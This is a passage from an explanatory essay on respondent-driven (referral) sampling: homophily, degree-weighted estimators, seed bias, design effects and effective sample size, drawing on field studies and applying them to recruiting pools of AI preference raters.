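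An unusual study of people who inject drugs in Hartford, Connecticut, collected that information. It recruited 527 people by referral, starting with six seeds. Participants also named the other eligible people they knew, and the researchers matched the names using photographs, addresses and help from outreach workers. This produced a network of 2,626 people.

| Trait | Homophily, full network | Homophily, range from referral data alone | Preferential recruitment, full network | Preferential recruitment, range from referral data alone |
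|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.009 | −0.08 to 0.10 | 0.004 | −0.19 to 0.53 |
| Crack use | 0.003 | −0.08 to 0.07 | −0.001 | −0.27 to 0.45 |
| Homelessness | 0.000 | −0.08 to 0.07 | 0.045 | −0.22 to 0.50 |

Each range contains every homophily value compatible with the coupon records, the participants' traits and the number of contacts they reported. All the ranges include zero, so without the full network the researchers could not have told whether participants favoured or avoided people like themselves.

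The homophily figures make the effect look weaker than it is. Very few pairs among the 2,626 people knew each other, which keeps the correlation low. By a rough calculation from the published totals, the figure for gender would be only about 0.04 if every tie joined two people of the same gender. The observed 0.009 is about a fifth of that. Preferential recruitment is easier to interpret. On homelessness, recruits matched their recruiters 4.5 percentage points more often than they would have if invitations had been random.

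A later analysis of the same network, *Empirical evidence of recruitment bias in a network study* (2019), rejected the hypothesis that recruitment was random. Participants recruited contacts whose housing situation differed from their own at 0.61 times the rate of other contacts. They recruited people with whom they shared drug preparation at 2.8 times the rate of those with whom they did not. Averages over a single trait, like those in the table, can miss a preference for close associates.

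Health researchers still calculate "homophily" from referral records alone, and the figures can be unstable. *Understanding recruitment* compares two arms of a study that selected their seeds in different ways. On a scale where zero means no tendency either way, sex workers scored −0.20 in one arm, meaning they tended not to recruit other sex workers, and 0.10 in the other. In simulations in *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations*, a preference for inviting people of the same gender inflated measured homophily by about 15 percent on average, whereas random invitations left it unbiased. A company can use figures like these to describe recruitment, as long as it doesn't treat them as a measure of whom its raters know.

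The remedy depends on the cause. If work users know few home users, the company can recruit more seeds among home users. If they know many but don't refer them, new seeds won't change how people choose whom to refer, but different instructions or a different bonus might.

Recruiters can also all favour the same kind of person, whether or not that person resembles them. Beaudry and Gile (2020), in *Correcting for differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data using ego-network information*, distinguish this from favouring people like oneself and from favouring a type of relationship, such as friends over acquaintances. A bonus that depends on passing a screening test encourages everyone to invite the best-qualified people they know. Suppose half of every rater's contacts have a doctorate, and all raters invite those contacts four times as readily as the rest. Then 80 percent of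 recruits will have doctorates, whoever recruited them. The table gives λ₂ = 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, so a company that checked only whether recruits resembled their recruiters would miss the preference for people with doctorates.

The resulting errors can be large. In simulations where 20 percent of people had a trait and all recruiters were twice as likely to choose contacts of a kind that tended to have it, two standard RDS estimators were too high by about a third. With homophily in the network as well, they were too high by about 60 percent, which would turn a true share of 20 percent into an estimate of 32 percent. Beaudry and Gile also show that φ can be measured if recruiters accurately report the make-up of their contacts. This takes much less work than mapping a whole network.

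### Checks that use the referral chains

Gile, Johnston and Salganik (2012), in *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling*, tried out practical checks on 12 studies from the Dominican Republic. The studies covered 3,866 sex workers, drug users and men who have sex with men, and 43 percent of participants came back for a second interview.

One check is to recalculate an estimate after each new recruit and plot the results in order. Among drug users in the city of Barahona, the estimated rate of daily drug use would have been 8 percent based on the first 50 respondents and 67 percent based on the last 50. The early recruits were clearly unusual, and the estimate was still rising when the study ended. An estimate of unprotected sex from the same people stayed level throughout the second half of recruitment. Researchers therefore need a separate plot for each question they care about, and an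 AI company would too.

Another check is to compare the recruitment trees that start from different seeds. None of the seven seeds among the men in Santo Domingo used drugs daily. Three large trees made up most of that sample, and the estimate of daily drug use from one of them was completely different from the others. This suggests that the men belonged to separate communities with few links between them.

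Comparing trees can reveal problems that a recruitment table doesn't show. Gile and colleagues imagine a city where sex workers on the street and in brothels rarely know each other and differ in how often they use condoms. A table of who recruited whom by condom use might show little homophily, even though the estimate of condom use would depend on which community the chains had entered. The same could happen with two forums in a rater pool. But if all the seeds come from one forum and no chain leaves it, the trees will give similar estimates, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

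The researchers also compared recruits with the people who could have been recruited. They asked drug users how many of their contacts had jobs and, at the second interview, whether the people they had given coupons to had jobs. The recruits then reported their own employment. In all four cities, the share with jobs was higher among invitees than among contacts, and higher still among recruits. Taken at face value, these figures mean that recruiters favoured contacts with jobs and that invitees with jobs were more likely to turn up.

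Another possible explanation is that having a job is respectable, so people may be more willing to claim it for themselves and their close friends than for more distant contacts. Recruiters also gave inconsistent answers. In 9 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the city, they said they had given coupons to more employed people than they had earlier said they knew. I take the result as a good reason to ask these questions, but as weak evidence about the size of the effect.

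Recruiters also differ in how many people they bring in. Among sex workers in the city of Higuey, those with HIV recruited half as many people as those without it. Across the 12 studies, between 26 and 69 percent of attempts to recruit an eligible person did not lead to an interview.

### Questions for a rater pool

Nobody seems to have published this three-stage comparison for a pool of AI raters, but a company could adapt the questions easily. If it suspects that programmers are crowding out other users, it might ask:

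| When | Question | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | How many adults do you know who use this chatbot, and how many of them are programmers? | The make-up of the rater's contacts |
| At sign-up | Are you a programmer? How do you know the person who told you about this work? | The recruit's own group and the type of tie |
| Two weeks later | How many of these people did you invite, and how many of those are programmers? | The make-up of the invitees |
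| Two weeks later | How many said no, and why? | Losses that the recruiter did not choose |
| Two weeks later | Would the people you invited have invited you, if they had joined first? | Whether the ties run in both directions |

Suppose programmers make up 30 percent of contacts, 50 percent of invitees and 60 percent of recruits. The odds of being a programmer rise from 3:7 to 1:1 when raters choose whom to invite, a factor of about 2.3, and by a further factor of 1.5 between invitation and entry. The company should count the applicants it rejected separately, because otherwise they will be mistaken for invitees who chose not to join.

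These questions only work for traits that friends can see. Raters usually know what their friends do for a living, but they are unlikely to know whether a friend prefers short answers. To measure whether recruits share their recruiters' tastes, the company could give every newcomer the same 20 pairs of answers to judge before they start work, and build the recruitment table from those judgments.

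Even the number of contacts is hard to report reliably. In the Dominican studies, people reported at both interviews how many eligible contacts they had seen in the past week. The rank correlation between the two answers, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same place in the order, ranged from 0.17 to 0.47. Some of the change was real, since people see different friends in different weeks, but answers to questions that didn't specify a period were only slightly more consistent.

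## Estimating a population from a referral sample

Inconsistent contact counts matter because respondent-driven sampling uses contact counts to correct for some people being more likely than others to enter a referral sample. Researchers estimate each person's chance of entering from the number of people who could have recruited them, and give less weight to people with a higher chance.

### Coupons and chains

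*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced the method for hidden populations, which are groups with no sampling frame whose members could be harmed if others knew they belonged. Chatbot users rarely need to hide, but a company may still have no list of the ones it wants. Its e-mail list, for example, doesn't show who depends on a screen reader.

The organiser starts with a few seeds, usually whoever is easy to reach. Each seed answers the survey, says how many members of the target population they know, and gets typically three coupons to pass on to contacts. Every contact who brings in a coupon then does the same. The seeds' recruits form wave 1, their recruits form wave 2, and so on.

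Limiting how many coupons each person can hand out keeps the recruitment chains long. If ten seeds could each bring in 50 people, a sample of 500 would be complete after one wave, and everyone in it would know a seed. If each person can bring in at most two others, the same ten seeds need five waves, and most of the people in the fifth may never have met a seed.

### Why inclusion depends on degree

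Salganik and Heckathorn (2004), in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, showed that under certain conditions the bias of an RDS estimate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, regardless of how the organiser chose the seeds. They model recruitment as a random walk, in which each person recruits one of their contacts at random.

Suppose that among four raters, Ana knows Ben, Chloe and Dan. Ben and Chloe also know each other, but Dan knows only Ana. Their degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. A long random walk among them will spend 3/8 of its steps with Ana, 2/8 each with Ben and Chloe, and 1/8 with Dan. We can check Ana's share by adding up the steps that lead to her. Ben and Chloe each pass the walk to her half the time and Dan always does, which gives (2/8 × 1/2) + (2/8 × 1/2) + 1/8 = 3/8.

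The same reasoning works for any network of mutual ties. Let dᵢ be person i's degree and D the sum of everyone's degrees, and suppose the chain is at each person i with probability dᵢ/D. That person passes it to each of their dᵢ contacts with probability 1/dᵢ, so the chain travels along each tie, in each direction, with probability 1/D. Person j has dⱼ ties, so the chain reaches j next with probability dⱼ/D. These probabilities stay the same from one step to the next. If the network is connected and contains at least one triangle of mutual acquaintances, the chain's probabilities approach these values wherever it starts.

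Homophily does not change this result, but it can make the chain take a very long time to reach it.

### Weighting by the number of contacts

If a person with 20 contacts is four times as likely to enter the sample as a person with 5, each answer from the first should count a quarter as much. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, turned this into an estimator:

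estimate = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/dᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if rater i favours an answer and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the number of contacts rater i reports. Suppose a pool of 200 raters compares answers X and Y. Of these, 120 have 20 contacts each, and 70 percent of them favour X. The other 80 have 5 contacts each, and 40 percent of them favour X.

| | Raters | Favour X | Weight of each | All raters, weighted | Favour X, weighted |
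|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 contacts | 120 | 84 | 1/20 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 5 contacts | 80 | 32 | 1/5 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Total | 200 | 116 | | 22 | 10.6 |

The raw share favouring X is 116/200, or 58 percent. The weighted share is 10.6/22, or 48 percent, so the correction changes which option wins. After weighting, people with 5 contacts make up an estimated 73 percent of the population, although they are 40 percent of the pool. If both groups had favoured X at the same rate, the raw and weighted shares would have been equal.

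Volz and Heckathorn's estimator uses degrees but not the links between recruiters and recruits, while Salganik and Heckathorn's earlier one needs both. The earlier estimator relies on the fact that work users have as many ties to home users as home users have to work users. Suppose each group refers the other 10 percent of the time, but work users have twice as many contacts on average. The two counts of ties can match only if there are twice as many home users as work users, so home users must be two-thirds of the population. In simulations reported in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Gile and Handcock, 2010), Volz and Heckathorn's estimator had the smaller error in nearly every case.

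### Would a rater pool meet the assumptions?

The first assumption is that the network is connected, because a referral chain can't reach people who have no ties linking them to it, even indirectly. Volz and Heckathorn considered this a minor concern. In a purely random network, an average of five ties per person is enough to connect about 99 percent of people, and jazz musicians in a New York study reported an average of 109 contacts. Crowdworkers may be less connected, since Yin and colleagues found that most MTurk workers had no recorded tie to another worker. Even if many ties went unrecorded, chains that run through forums could miss a large number of people who work alone, and the estimate would then describe only the connected workers.

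Ties must also be mutual, so that anyone who can recruit a person could have been recruited by them. Ties between friends and colleagues mostly are. The tie between a job board and someone who signs up through its referral link is not, because that person could not have recruited the job board. Their chance of joining depended on which websites they read, and the number of friends they have is a poor guide to that chance.

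Another assumption is that people choose at random whom to invite. Volz and Heckathorn argue that non-random choices do no harm as long as they are unrelated to degree and to whatever the survey measures. They also report that recruitment tables rarely show one group attracting far more than its share of invitations. There is less reason for confidence when raters are offered referral bonuses, because the bonuses encourage them to invite their best-qualified friends, who may well prefer technical answers.

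Reported degrees only have to be accurate relative to one another. If everybody reports twice as many contacts as they have, the factor cancels and the estimate stays at 48 percent. But degree comes from one vague question, and if only the raters with 5 contacts answer 10, the estimate rises to 53 percent and X wins again.

The random walk model is also based on the assumption that everyone accepts an invitation. If people with few contacts were only half as willing as others to join, the pool would include 40 of them instead of 80, and the estimate would again be 53 percent. The weights can't correct this, because a group that declines invitations looks the same in the data as a small group. Company screening has the same effect, and so does pay, since an hourly rate that attracts a new graduate may not interest a senior lawyer.

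Finally, the model allows a chain to return to the same person, whereas a real study interviews each person once. This hardly matters if the sample is a small part of the population. But a company that needs Welsh-speaking pharmacists might recruit most of those who exist. Everybody's chance of inclusion is then close to 1 whatever their degree, so weighting by degree creates an error. In Gile and Handcock's simulations of a group with three times as many contacts as other people, when the sample included 95 percent of the population, the weighted estimate of the group's size was less than half the true figure, and the unweighted average would have been more accurate.

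### How long the seeds' influence lasts

Suppose, as before, that half the users of a chatbot use it for work and half at home, and that λ₂ is 0.8. If all the seeds are work users, the share of work users in wave k is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ

| Wave | Seeds | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work users | 100% | 90% | 76% | 63% | 55% |

Researchers often treat about six waves as enough. Here the sixth wave is still 13 points off, and an estimate also includes the earlier waves, which are further off. If everyone brings in one recruit, waves 1 to 10 together are 68 percent work users. If everyone brings in two, the figure is 57 percent, because the later waves are much larger than the earlier ones. Weighting by degree wouldn't help if work users and home users had the same number of contacts.

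Gile and Handcock tested how much this matters by simulating networks of 1,000 people, with most settings taken from a pilot study of drug users in New York. Each person had seven contacts on average. A fifth of the people were infected, and two infected people were five times as likely to know each other as an infected and an uninfected person. Each simulated study recruited 500 people, and Gile and Handcock applied Volz and Heckathorn's estimator to the results.

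When seeds were chosen without regard to infection, the estimates were right on average, whether the sample came from 6 seeds over six waves or 20 seeds over four. When every seed was infected, the estimates were too high, and the four-wave samples were further off. Stronger homophily made this bias much larger. It also multiplied the variance of the estimates by 3.5, even when seeds were chosen without regard to infection.

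Dropping the seeds and the first wave removed nearly all the bias, but dropping the second wave as well overcorrected the estimates. With 20 infected seeds and perfect homophily, the seeds and first two waves would include 140 of the 200 infected people in the population (20 + 40 + 80), and none of them could be recruited again in later waves. This is a smaller risk for a company with a large population of users than for one looking for rare specialists.

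The rule against interviewing anyone twice unexpectedly reduced the bias from the seeds. When Gile and Handcock let chains return to people already in the sample, as the random-walk model assumes, that bias became far worse, because a chain could keep circulating among infected people.

They also made recruiters 20 percent more likely to choose an infected contact than an uninfected one. This raised the estimates by about the same amount whoever the seeds were. If 20 percent of a recruiter's contacts are infected, 23 percent of that recruiter's invitations go to infected people, since 0.2 × 1.2 ÷ (0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8) = 0.23. Longer chains don't remove this bias, because every recruiter adds to it.

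With a fixed budget, more seeds mean fewer waves. Gile and Handcock recommend learning, before recruitment starts, where the population divides, and choosing seeds from every part. If the divisions are very deep, they advise running a separate study in each part, or not using RDS at all. A company recruiting from two forums whose members rarely meet could run a study in each, and combine the two estimates if it knew roughly how many users each forum had.

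### A test against a known population

Simulations have to assume how people behave. To observe how they actually behave, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, ran an RDS survey in a population they already knew. These were the 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages, where a long-running health study took a census every year. Ten seeds and the men recruited after them received coupons, and could earn soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. In 54 days the survey reached 927 men, including the seeds.

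For most traits, the sample resembled the population fairly well. Where it didn't, weighting by degree generally failed to help:

| | Population | Sample | Weighted by degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 22.2% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| 50 and over | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Highest socio-economic group | 25.7% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Lowest socio-economic group | 21.4% | 26.6% | 29.0% |

Across all the traits, the RDS estimators improved on the raw sample only 31 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the estimator and on whether the researchers used the full sample or the first 250 men. The typical error rose from 6 points to 7. Between 50 and 74 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true figure.

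The theory correctly predicted that well-connected men would be more likely to be in the sample. Recruits knew 12.1 other household heads on average, compared with 9.2 in the population. But the groups that the sample missed didn't have markedly fewer contacts, so weighting by contacts could not correct for their absence.

Interviews suggested other reasons for the gaps. Some recruiters left out younger men because they didn't think of an unmarried man as the head of a household, although the researchers did. Soap and salt probably appealed less to richer men. Both problems could easily occur in a rater pool. Raters asked to invite "people who use this chatbot" may think only of those who use it all day, and a fee that suits some professions will be too low for others.

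McCreesh and colleagues also tried weights based on what they knew about the whole population, which improved 45 of the 52 estimates from the full sample. The sample could therefore produce much better estimates, but only because the researchers had the census. They concluded that RDS is a "potentially superior" form of convenience sampling. This was a single survey of men with no reason to hide, in villages where many people knew each other, and the researchers thought it might be a best case. I see little reason to expect a commercial referral scheme to do better.

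### Random seeds and three enormous chains

If biased seeds are a problem, an organiser who has a list could pick seeds from it at random. Maslovskaya, Perfetti Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling with Probability-Based Seeds*, tried this in the United Kingdom in summer 2025 to recruit people aged 18 to 24, who seldom answer surveys. Their seeds came from a panel whose members had been recruited through random samples of addresses. About half the seeds were in the target age group, and the rest were older.

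The researchers invited 820 seeds, of whom 317 took part and 183 agreed to recruit others. Only 49 brought in anyone who completed the survey. The study still ended with 2,229 recruits, of whom 2,047 (91.8 percent) came from chains started by three of those seeds. One chain accounted for just over half.

| | Number | Share of the seeds invited |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds invited | 820 | 100% |
| Took part | 317 | 38.7% |
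| Agreed to recruit | 183 | 22.3% |
| Had a recruit who completed the survey | 49 | 6.0% |
| Started one of the three large chains | 3 | 0.4% |

Random seeds remove the bias in who starts the chains, but the chains can still grow at different rates. In this study, almost the whole sample descended from three people. After a slow start, the researchers raised the reward from £5 to £10 and the number of coupons from three to five. Recruitment then sped up, and a single weekend in July brought in about two-fifths of the sample. The researchers had to stop early because the incentive money ran out, which cut off slower chains that might have made the sample slightly more balanced.

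On 16 July the team discovered that people were posting survey links on Reddit, and that at least one post explained how to get past the age check. They closed the affected chains. Ninety-six recruits said they did not know the person who had invited them. The team later asked everyone in the three large chains for their date of birth. Of the 1,544 who replied, 46 percent matched their original age, another 46 percent gave a different age that was still between 18 and 24, and 7.5 percent were too old or too young. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes or attempts to protect privacy. Even after the team removed everyone whose age didn't match, the three chains made up 87 percent of the recruits.

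The prize here was a £10 voucher. Referral bonuses for expert raters can be many times larger, so raters are presumably more tempted to post their links in public. However, platforms that check identity documents would catch some of the false claims.

The recruits also resembled their recruiters. When the recruiter was White, 85.5 percent of recruits were White, compared with 47.8 percent when the recruiter was not. When the recruiter was a graduate, 65.1 percent of recruits were graduates, compared with 25.8 percent when the recruiter was not. By the rule from the previous section, λ₂ is about 0.38 for ethnicity and 0.39 for education. Men and women mixed more, with a λ₂ of about 0.21.

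Those values are modest. With a λ₂ of 0.38, a chain should lose nearly all trace of its seed's ethnicity within four waves. But Maslovskaya and colleagues also measured how alike the people in each chain were, on a scale from 0 (no more alike than people in different chains) to 1, and got 0.66 for ethnicity and 0.86 for region. The intervals around these figures are wide because a few chains supplied most of the data. Still, the contrast between the modest λ₂ and the high similarity within chains suggests that each chain stayed within its own part of the country or its own social circle, a division that a recruitment table can miss.

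The study shows how recruitment went. The researchers left the accuracy of the resulting estimates to companion papers.

### Letting chance choose the recruits

Even with better seeds or longer chains, people still invite the contacts they prefer. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each participant lists as many eligible contacts as possible and the researcher draws the next recruits from the list at random. Participants earn a small sum for every contact they list, whether or not that person later completes the survey, so they have no reason to name only reliable friends.

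The method requires people to hand over names and numbers, which would be dangerous for drug users, so Visokay and colleagues recommend it only for groups that are hard to reach for practical reasons and face little stigma. The list should also be complete, or at least omit people roughly at random. Otherwise the participant's preferences still affect who is recruited.

The first simulation used a population of 10,000 with strong homophily and started from 76 seeds who were mostly young men. In the ordinary version, recruiters picked the contacts most like themselves 90 percent of the time. After 12 waves, this version had produced 900 participants, compared with 1,908 under random selection, because similar people kept naming the same contacts. But the sample approached the population's true age and sex composition only slightly faster with random selection, because invitations still had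 to travel through a homophilous network.

The field test took place among garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers went through their recent phone calls and received about 12 US cents for each of up to ten colleagues' numbers. In one arm, the researchers called the colleagues whom the worker felt most comfortable referring. In the other, they drew colleagues from the list at random. They compared six estimates with a 2017 household survey, using either ordinary degree weights or the tree bootstrap. The bootstrap redraws the seeds, then the recruits of each chosen seed, and so on down the chain, to see how much an estimate depends on who happened to be sampled.

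| Who chose the recruits | Method of estimation | Error (standardised) | Intervals that contained the 2017 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Degree weights | 3.71 | 0 of 6 |
| Worker | Tree bootstrap | 3.12 | 4 of 6 |
| Chance | Degree weights | 3.20 | 1 of 6 |
| Chance | Tree bootstrap | 2.50 | 5 of 6 |

Random selection reduced the error by 14 percent with degree weights and by 20 percent with the tree bootstrap, but it did worse for primary schooling under the tree bootstrap. The benchmark was more than three years old, so some of the measured error could be real change since then. Partway through the study, the researchers began adding some randomly chosen contacts to the arm in which workers chose, which may have made the two arms more alike.

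The results cover only men. Women gave so few referrals that their chains died out. Random selection can't reach people whom nobody lists, and following up every woman anyone named did not solve the problem either. The researchers point to women's smaller networks of colleagues, their limited access to phones and their fear of causing trouble for other workers.

This is probably the most practical remedy for AI companies. A company that already collects referrers' LinkedIn connections, as Mercor does, could screen the list for eligibility and then draw names at random. It would need a lawful way to contact people who had not asked to hear from it, and those people could still decline.

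### Pools without recruiter links or degrees

Most of these corrections need records that an ordinary rater pool may lack. A company that has contact counts but no recruiter codes can still use Volz and Heckathorn's weights, though it can't check whether the chains had moved away from their seeds. Without contact counts, neither estimator works. If the company assumes that every rater has the same number of contacts, Volz and Heckathorn's formula returns the raw average.

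A company with neither kind of record can still ask how wrong its recruitment would have to be to change the result. Suppose it knows only that 120 of its 200 raters came through a forum and favour X at 70 percent, while 80 came through an advert and favour it at 40 percent. If forum readers were r times as likely as other users to get in, the corrected share for X is

(84/r + 32) ÷ (120/r + 80)

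At r = 1 the estimate is the raw 58 percent, and at r = 3 it is exactly 50. So X has no majority if forum readers were more than three times as likely to join. They were ten times as likely in the earlier open-call example, so this company shouldn't rely on the majority for X. The calculation assumes that the raters who came by each route hold opinions typical of that route, which homophily makes doubtful.

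If the company knows the make-up of its users, it can also try demographic weights, the kind of correction that worked in Uganda. If it has an e-mail list, it could send the same comparison of X and Y to a few hundred users chosen from the list at random. This would miss users who don't reply or aren't on the list, but a large gap between the sample's answers and the pool's would be a strong warning, and finding it would require no assumptions about who knows whom.

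## Counting how much independent information a pool holds

The less precise the pool's figure is, the larger its gap from the random sample must be before it should worry the company. If 200 raters each compare 50 pairs of answers, the company has 10,000 comparisons, and software that treats them as independent will report a margin of error of about one percentage point. The true margin may be several times as wide, because someone who likes short answers will tend to pick the short one in pair after pair, so after the first few choices the rest reveal little about other users. Raters from the same referral chain may also share that taste.

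### Design effect and effective sample size

The design effect d measures the loss of precision:

d = variance of the pool's estimate ÷ variance of the estimate from a simple random sample of the same size

A pool of n people with a design effect of d has an effective sample size of n/d, the size of the random sample that would give equally precise estimates. A pool of 500 people with a design effect of 10 gives estimates as precise as those from 50 people drawn at random.

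A simple approximation applies when answers come in clusters of b, and any two answers in a cluster have the same correlation ρ. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer. The sum of b answers then has variance bσ² + b(b − 1)ρσ², because each answer pairs with b − 1 others and each pairing adds ρσ². Dividing by b² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

(σ²/b) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would give σ²/b, so the design effect is 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

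Suppose each of the 200 raters judges 50 randomly chosen pairs, and two answers by the same rater have a correlation ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 10,000 comparisons are worth about 1,700 independent ones. Asking each rater for 100 comparisons instead of 50 would raise that figure only to about 1,830, while recruiting 200 more raters of the same kind to judge 50 pairs each would double it to about 3,400. One rater's answers can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 10, independent answers, no matter how many pairs that rater judges.

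Referral adds a second layer of clustering. Suppose the raters came through ten chains of 20, and answers by different raters in the same chain have a correlation of only 0.02. Each answer now has 49 companions from the same rater and 19 × 50 = 950 from the rest of the chain, so

d = 1 + 49 × 0.1 + 950 × 0.02 = 24.9

The 10,000 comparisons now hold about as much information as 400 independent ones. The correlation within a chain is a fifth of the correlation within a rater, but it lowers that number more because it affects many more pairs of answers. One answer from each rater would have been equivalent to about 145 independent answers, so the other 9,800 comparisons add the equivalent of about 255.

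### Why branching makes it worse

The cluster formula treats everyone in a chain as equally alike, but people many referrals apart usually have less in common than a recruiter and their recruit. Goel and Salganik (2009), in *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo*, worked out what happens when similarity is multiplied by λ₂ with each referral. Their example has two equal groups that each recruit their own members 90 percent of the time, so λ₂ is 0.8, as in the table of work and home users. Thirty percent of one group and 10 percent of the other are infected. Their formula gives a correlation in infection of just 0.05 between a recruiter and their recruit.

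In Goel and Salganik's model, if everyone recruits exactly one person, 500 participants provide as much information as 335 people drawn at random. If each participant instead recruits between zero and three others, in proportions taken from a study of drug users in two Mexican cities, the equivalent random sample falls to 136 people.

Branching keeps the people in a sample close together. In a single chain of 511 people, the first and last are 510 referrals apart. If each person instead recruits two others, the sample reaches 511 after eight waves, and no two members are more than 16 referrals apart.

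Something other than the trait being measured divides the network, as in the earlier case of street and brothel sex workers. Infected and uninfected people mix quite freely here, and the extra variance arises because the network's two groups have different infection rates.

### Simulations on real and synthetic networks

In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated recruitment on 85 previously mapped networks to see how large design effects might be in practice. One network, from the Project 90 study, linked 4,430 people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools, from the Add Health study. Goel and Salganik ran 10,000 simulated studies on each network, each starting with ten seeds and stopping at 500 participants.

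The simulations tested the method under ideal conditions, in which all the assumptions behind weighting by degree held. The estimates were right on average but varied widely from one simulated study to the next. The median design effect was 11.0 in Project 90 and 5.9 in the schools. In a review of 91 field studies, more than half had planned for a design effect below 1.5, and none had planned for 2.5 or more.

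The usual confidence intervals understated the uncertainty. A 95 percent interval should contain the true figure in 95 percent of studies, but the median rate was 52 percent for the traits in Project 90 and 62 percent for those in the schools.

In *Evaluating variance estimators for respondent-driven sampling*, Spiller, Gile and colleagues (2018) got much better results from 40 synthetic populations they built from surveys of people who inject drugs in the United States.

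| | Project 90 | Add Health schools | Synthetic drug-user populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1 | 84 | 40 |
| Typical design effect | 11.0 | 5.9 | 1 to 3 |
| 500 participants are worth | 45 | 85 | 167 to 500 |
| 95% intervals that contained the truth | 52% | 62% | 93% |

Part of the difference comes from how the simulations treated people who had already taken part. Goel and Salganik let participants enter the sample more than once, so someone with five contacts would pick their own recruiter one time in five, duplicating an answer already in the sample. Spiller and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to this choice and to how they calculated intervals. A company would normally enrol each rater only once, which is a reason to expect lower design effects than Goel and Salganik's.

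The networks probably matter too. A survey records who recruited whom but misses most of the surrounding network, so a synthetic network built from it may lack real divisions. Goel and Salganik made this criticism of earlier simulations. Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, studied 215 real networks from schools and from universities on Facebook. In the university networks, the average design effect was about 3 for estimates of the share of women, but between 50 and 60 for the share of first-year students. Verdery and colleagues also let people re-enter the sample, so these figures may be somewhat high. But re-entry affected both traits, so it can't explain why one design effect was so much larger than the other.

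Verdery and colleagues traced the narrow intervals to an assumption that a recruit's group depends only on the recruiter's group, and not on who came earlier in the chain. Their tests rejected this assumption in almost every network. For the share of girls in the schools, the true design effect averaged between 8 and 9, while a standard formula applied to the samples gave about 1.3 or 1.4. The homophily visible in a sample did not reliably indicate how far off the formula was. A low design effect calculated from a single recruitment drive is therefore weak evidence that the true one is low. Even so, *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects*, which covers nine field studies in six countries, warns that planning for a design effect of 2 may not be enough.

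None of these networks consisted of AI raters. A company could assume a design effect of 3 as a moderate guess, then check whether its conclusion would still hold at 10. In the earlier comparison of answers X and Y, 58 percent of 200 raters favoured X. If the raters were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 51 to 65 percent. With a design effect of 3, it would run from 46 to 70 percent. Any design effect above about 1.4 would put the majority for X in doubt, because the interval would include 50 percent.

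### When a larger sample stops helping as much

Design effects can also grow as the sample grows. Rohe (2017), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, found that they keep growing if m, the average number of people each participant recruits, is above 1/λ₂², and stay bounded if m is below it.

Suppose everyone recruits m people. After h waves the sample contains roughly mʰ people, and any two of them are at most 2h referrals apart, so the correlation between them is at least some fixed multiple of λ₂²ʰ. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of these correlations, which cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. In the long run, each extra wave therefore multiplies the sample size by about m but can reduce the variance to no less than λ₂² times its previous value.

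The variance of a random sample that grew at the same speed would be multiplied by 1/m with each wave. If λ₂² is larger than 1/m, the referral sample's variance shrinks more slowly than that, and in the long run its design effect grows by a factor of about mλ₂² per wave. If λ₂² is smaller than 1/m, distant pairs matter less and less, and the design effect levels off.

For λ₂ = 0.8, the threshold is 1/0.64, or about 1.56 recruits per person. If everyone recruits two people, each wave doubles the sample but only reduces the variance to 64 percent of its previous value. Halving the standard error requires cutting the variance to a quarter, which takes about 3.1 more waves (0.64^3.1 ≈ 0.25) and makes the sample about 8.6 times as large. With random sampling, the sample would only have to be four times as large.

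The table applies this to the two-group example, with 30 and 10 percent infected, one randomly chosen seed and two recruits for every participant.

| Waves after the seed | Participants | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 2.1 | 31 |
| 8 | 511 | 3.9 | 130 |
| 11 | 4,095 | 7.9 | 518 |

Between the last two rows, the sample grows eightfold but the effective sample size grows only about fourfold. If each participant had recruited one person instead of two, the design effect would have stayed near 1.5, and 4,095 participants would have given an effective sample size of about 2,700.

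Rohe also uses the threshold to explain the narrow intervals in Goel and Salganik's simulations. Participants in those simulations recruited 1.5 people on average, which is above the threshold whenever λ₂ exceeds about 0.82. But the standard method of calculating intervals simulates a single unbranched chain, in which m is 1, and 1 is never above the threshold.

Rohe's mathematics assumes that participants choose recruits at random and can enter the sample repeatedly. In simulations without repeat entry, on networks of 10,000 people with m = 2, the design effect was still roughly flat at λ₂ = 0.6 and rising quickly at 0.8. Like weighting by degree, the approximation breaks down once the sample is a large part of the population. The threshold also doesn't measure the size of the design effect. A study below it can have a large design effect that has stopped growing, while a small study above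 it may lose little information, as the first row of the table shows.

The λ₂ in the formula is for the whole network. An estimate from a table of referrals by one trait can be much lower than this value but, apart from sampling error, can't be higher. The λ₂ of 0.38 for ethnicity in the British study would put the threshold at about seven recruits per person, which looks safe, but any stronger division that the table missed could make the true threshold much lower.

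### Recruiting for more independent answers

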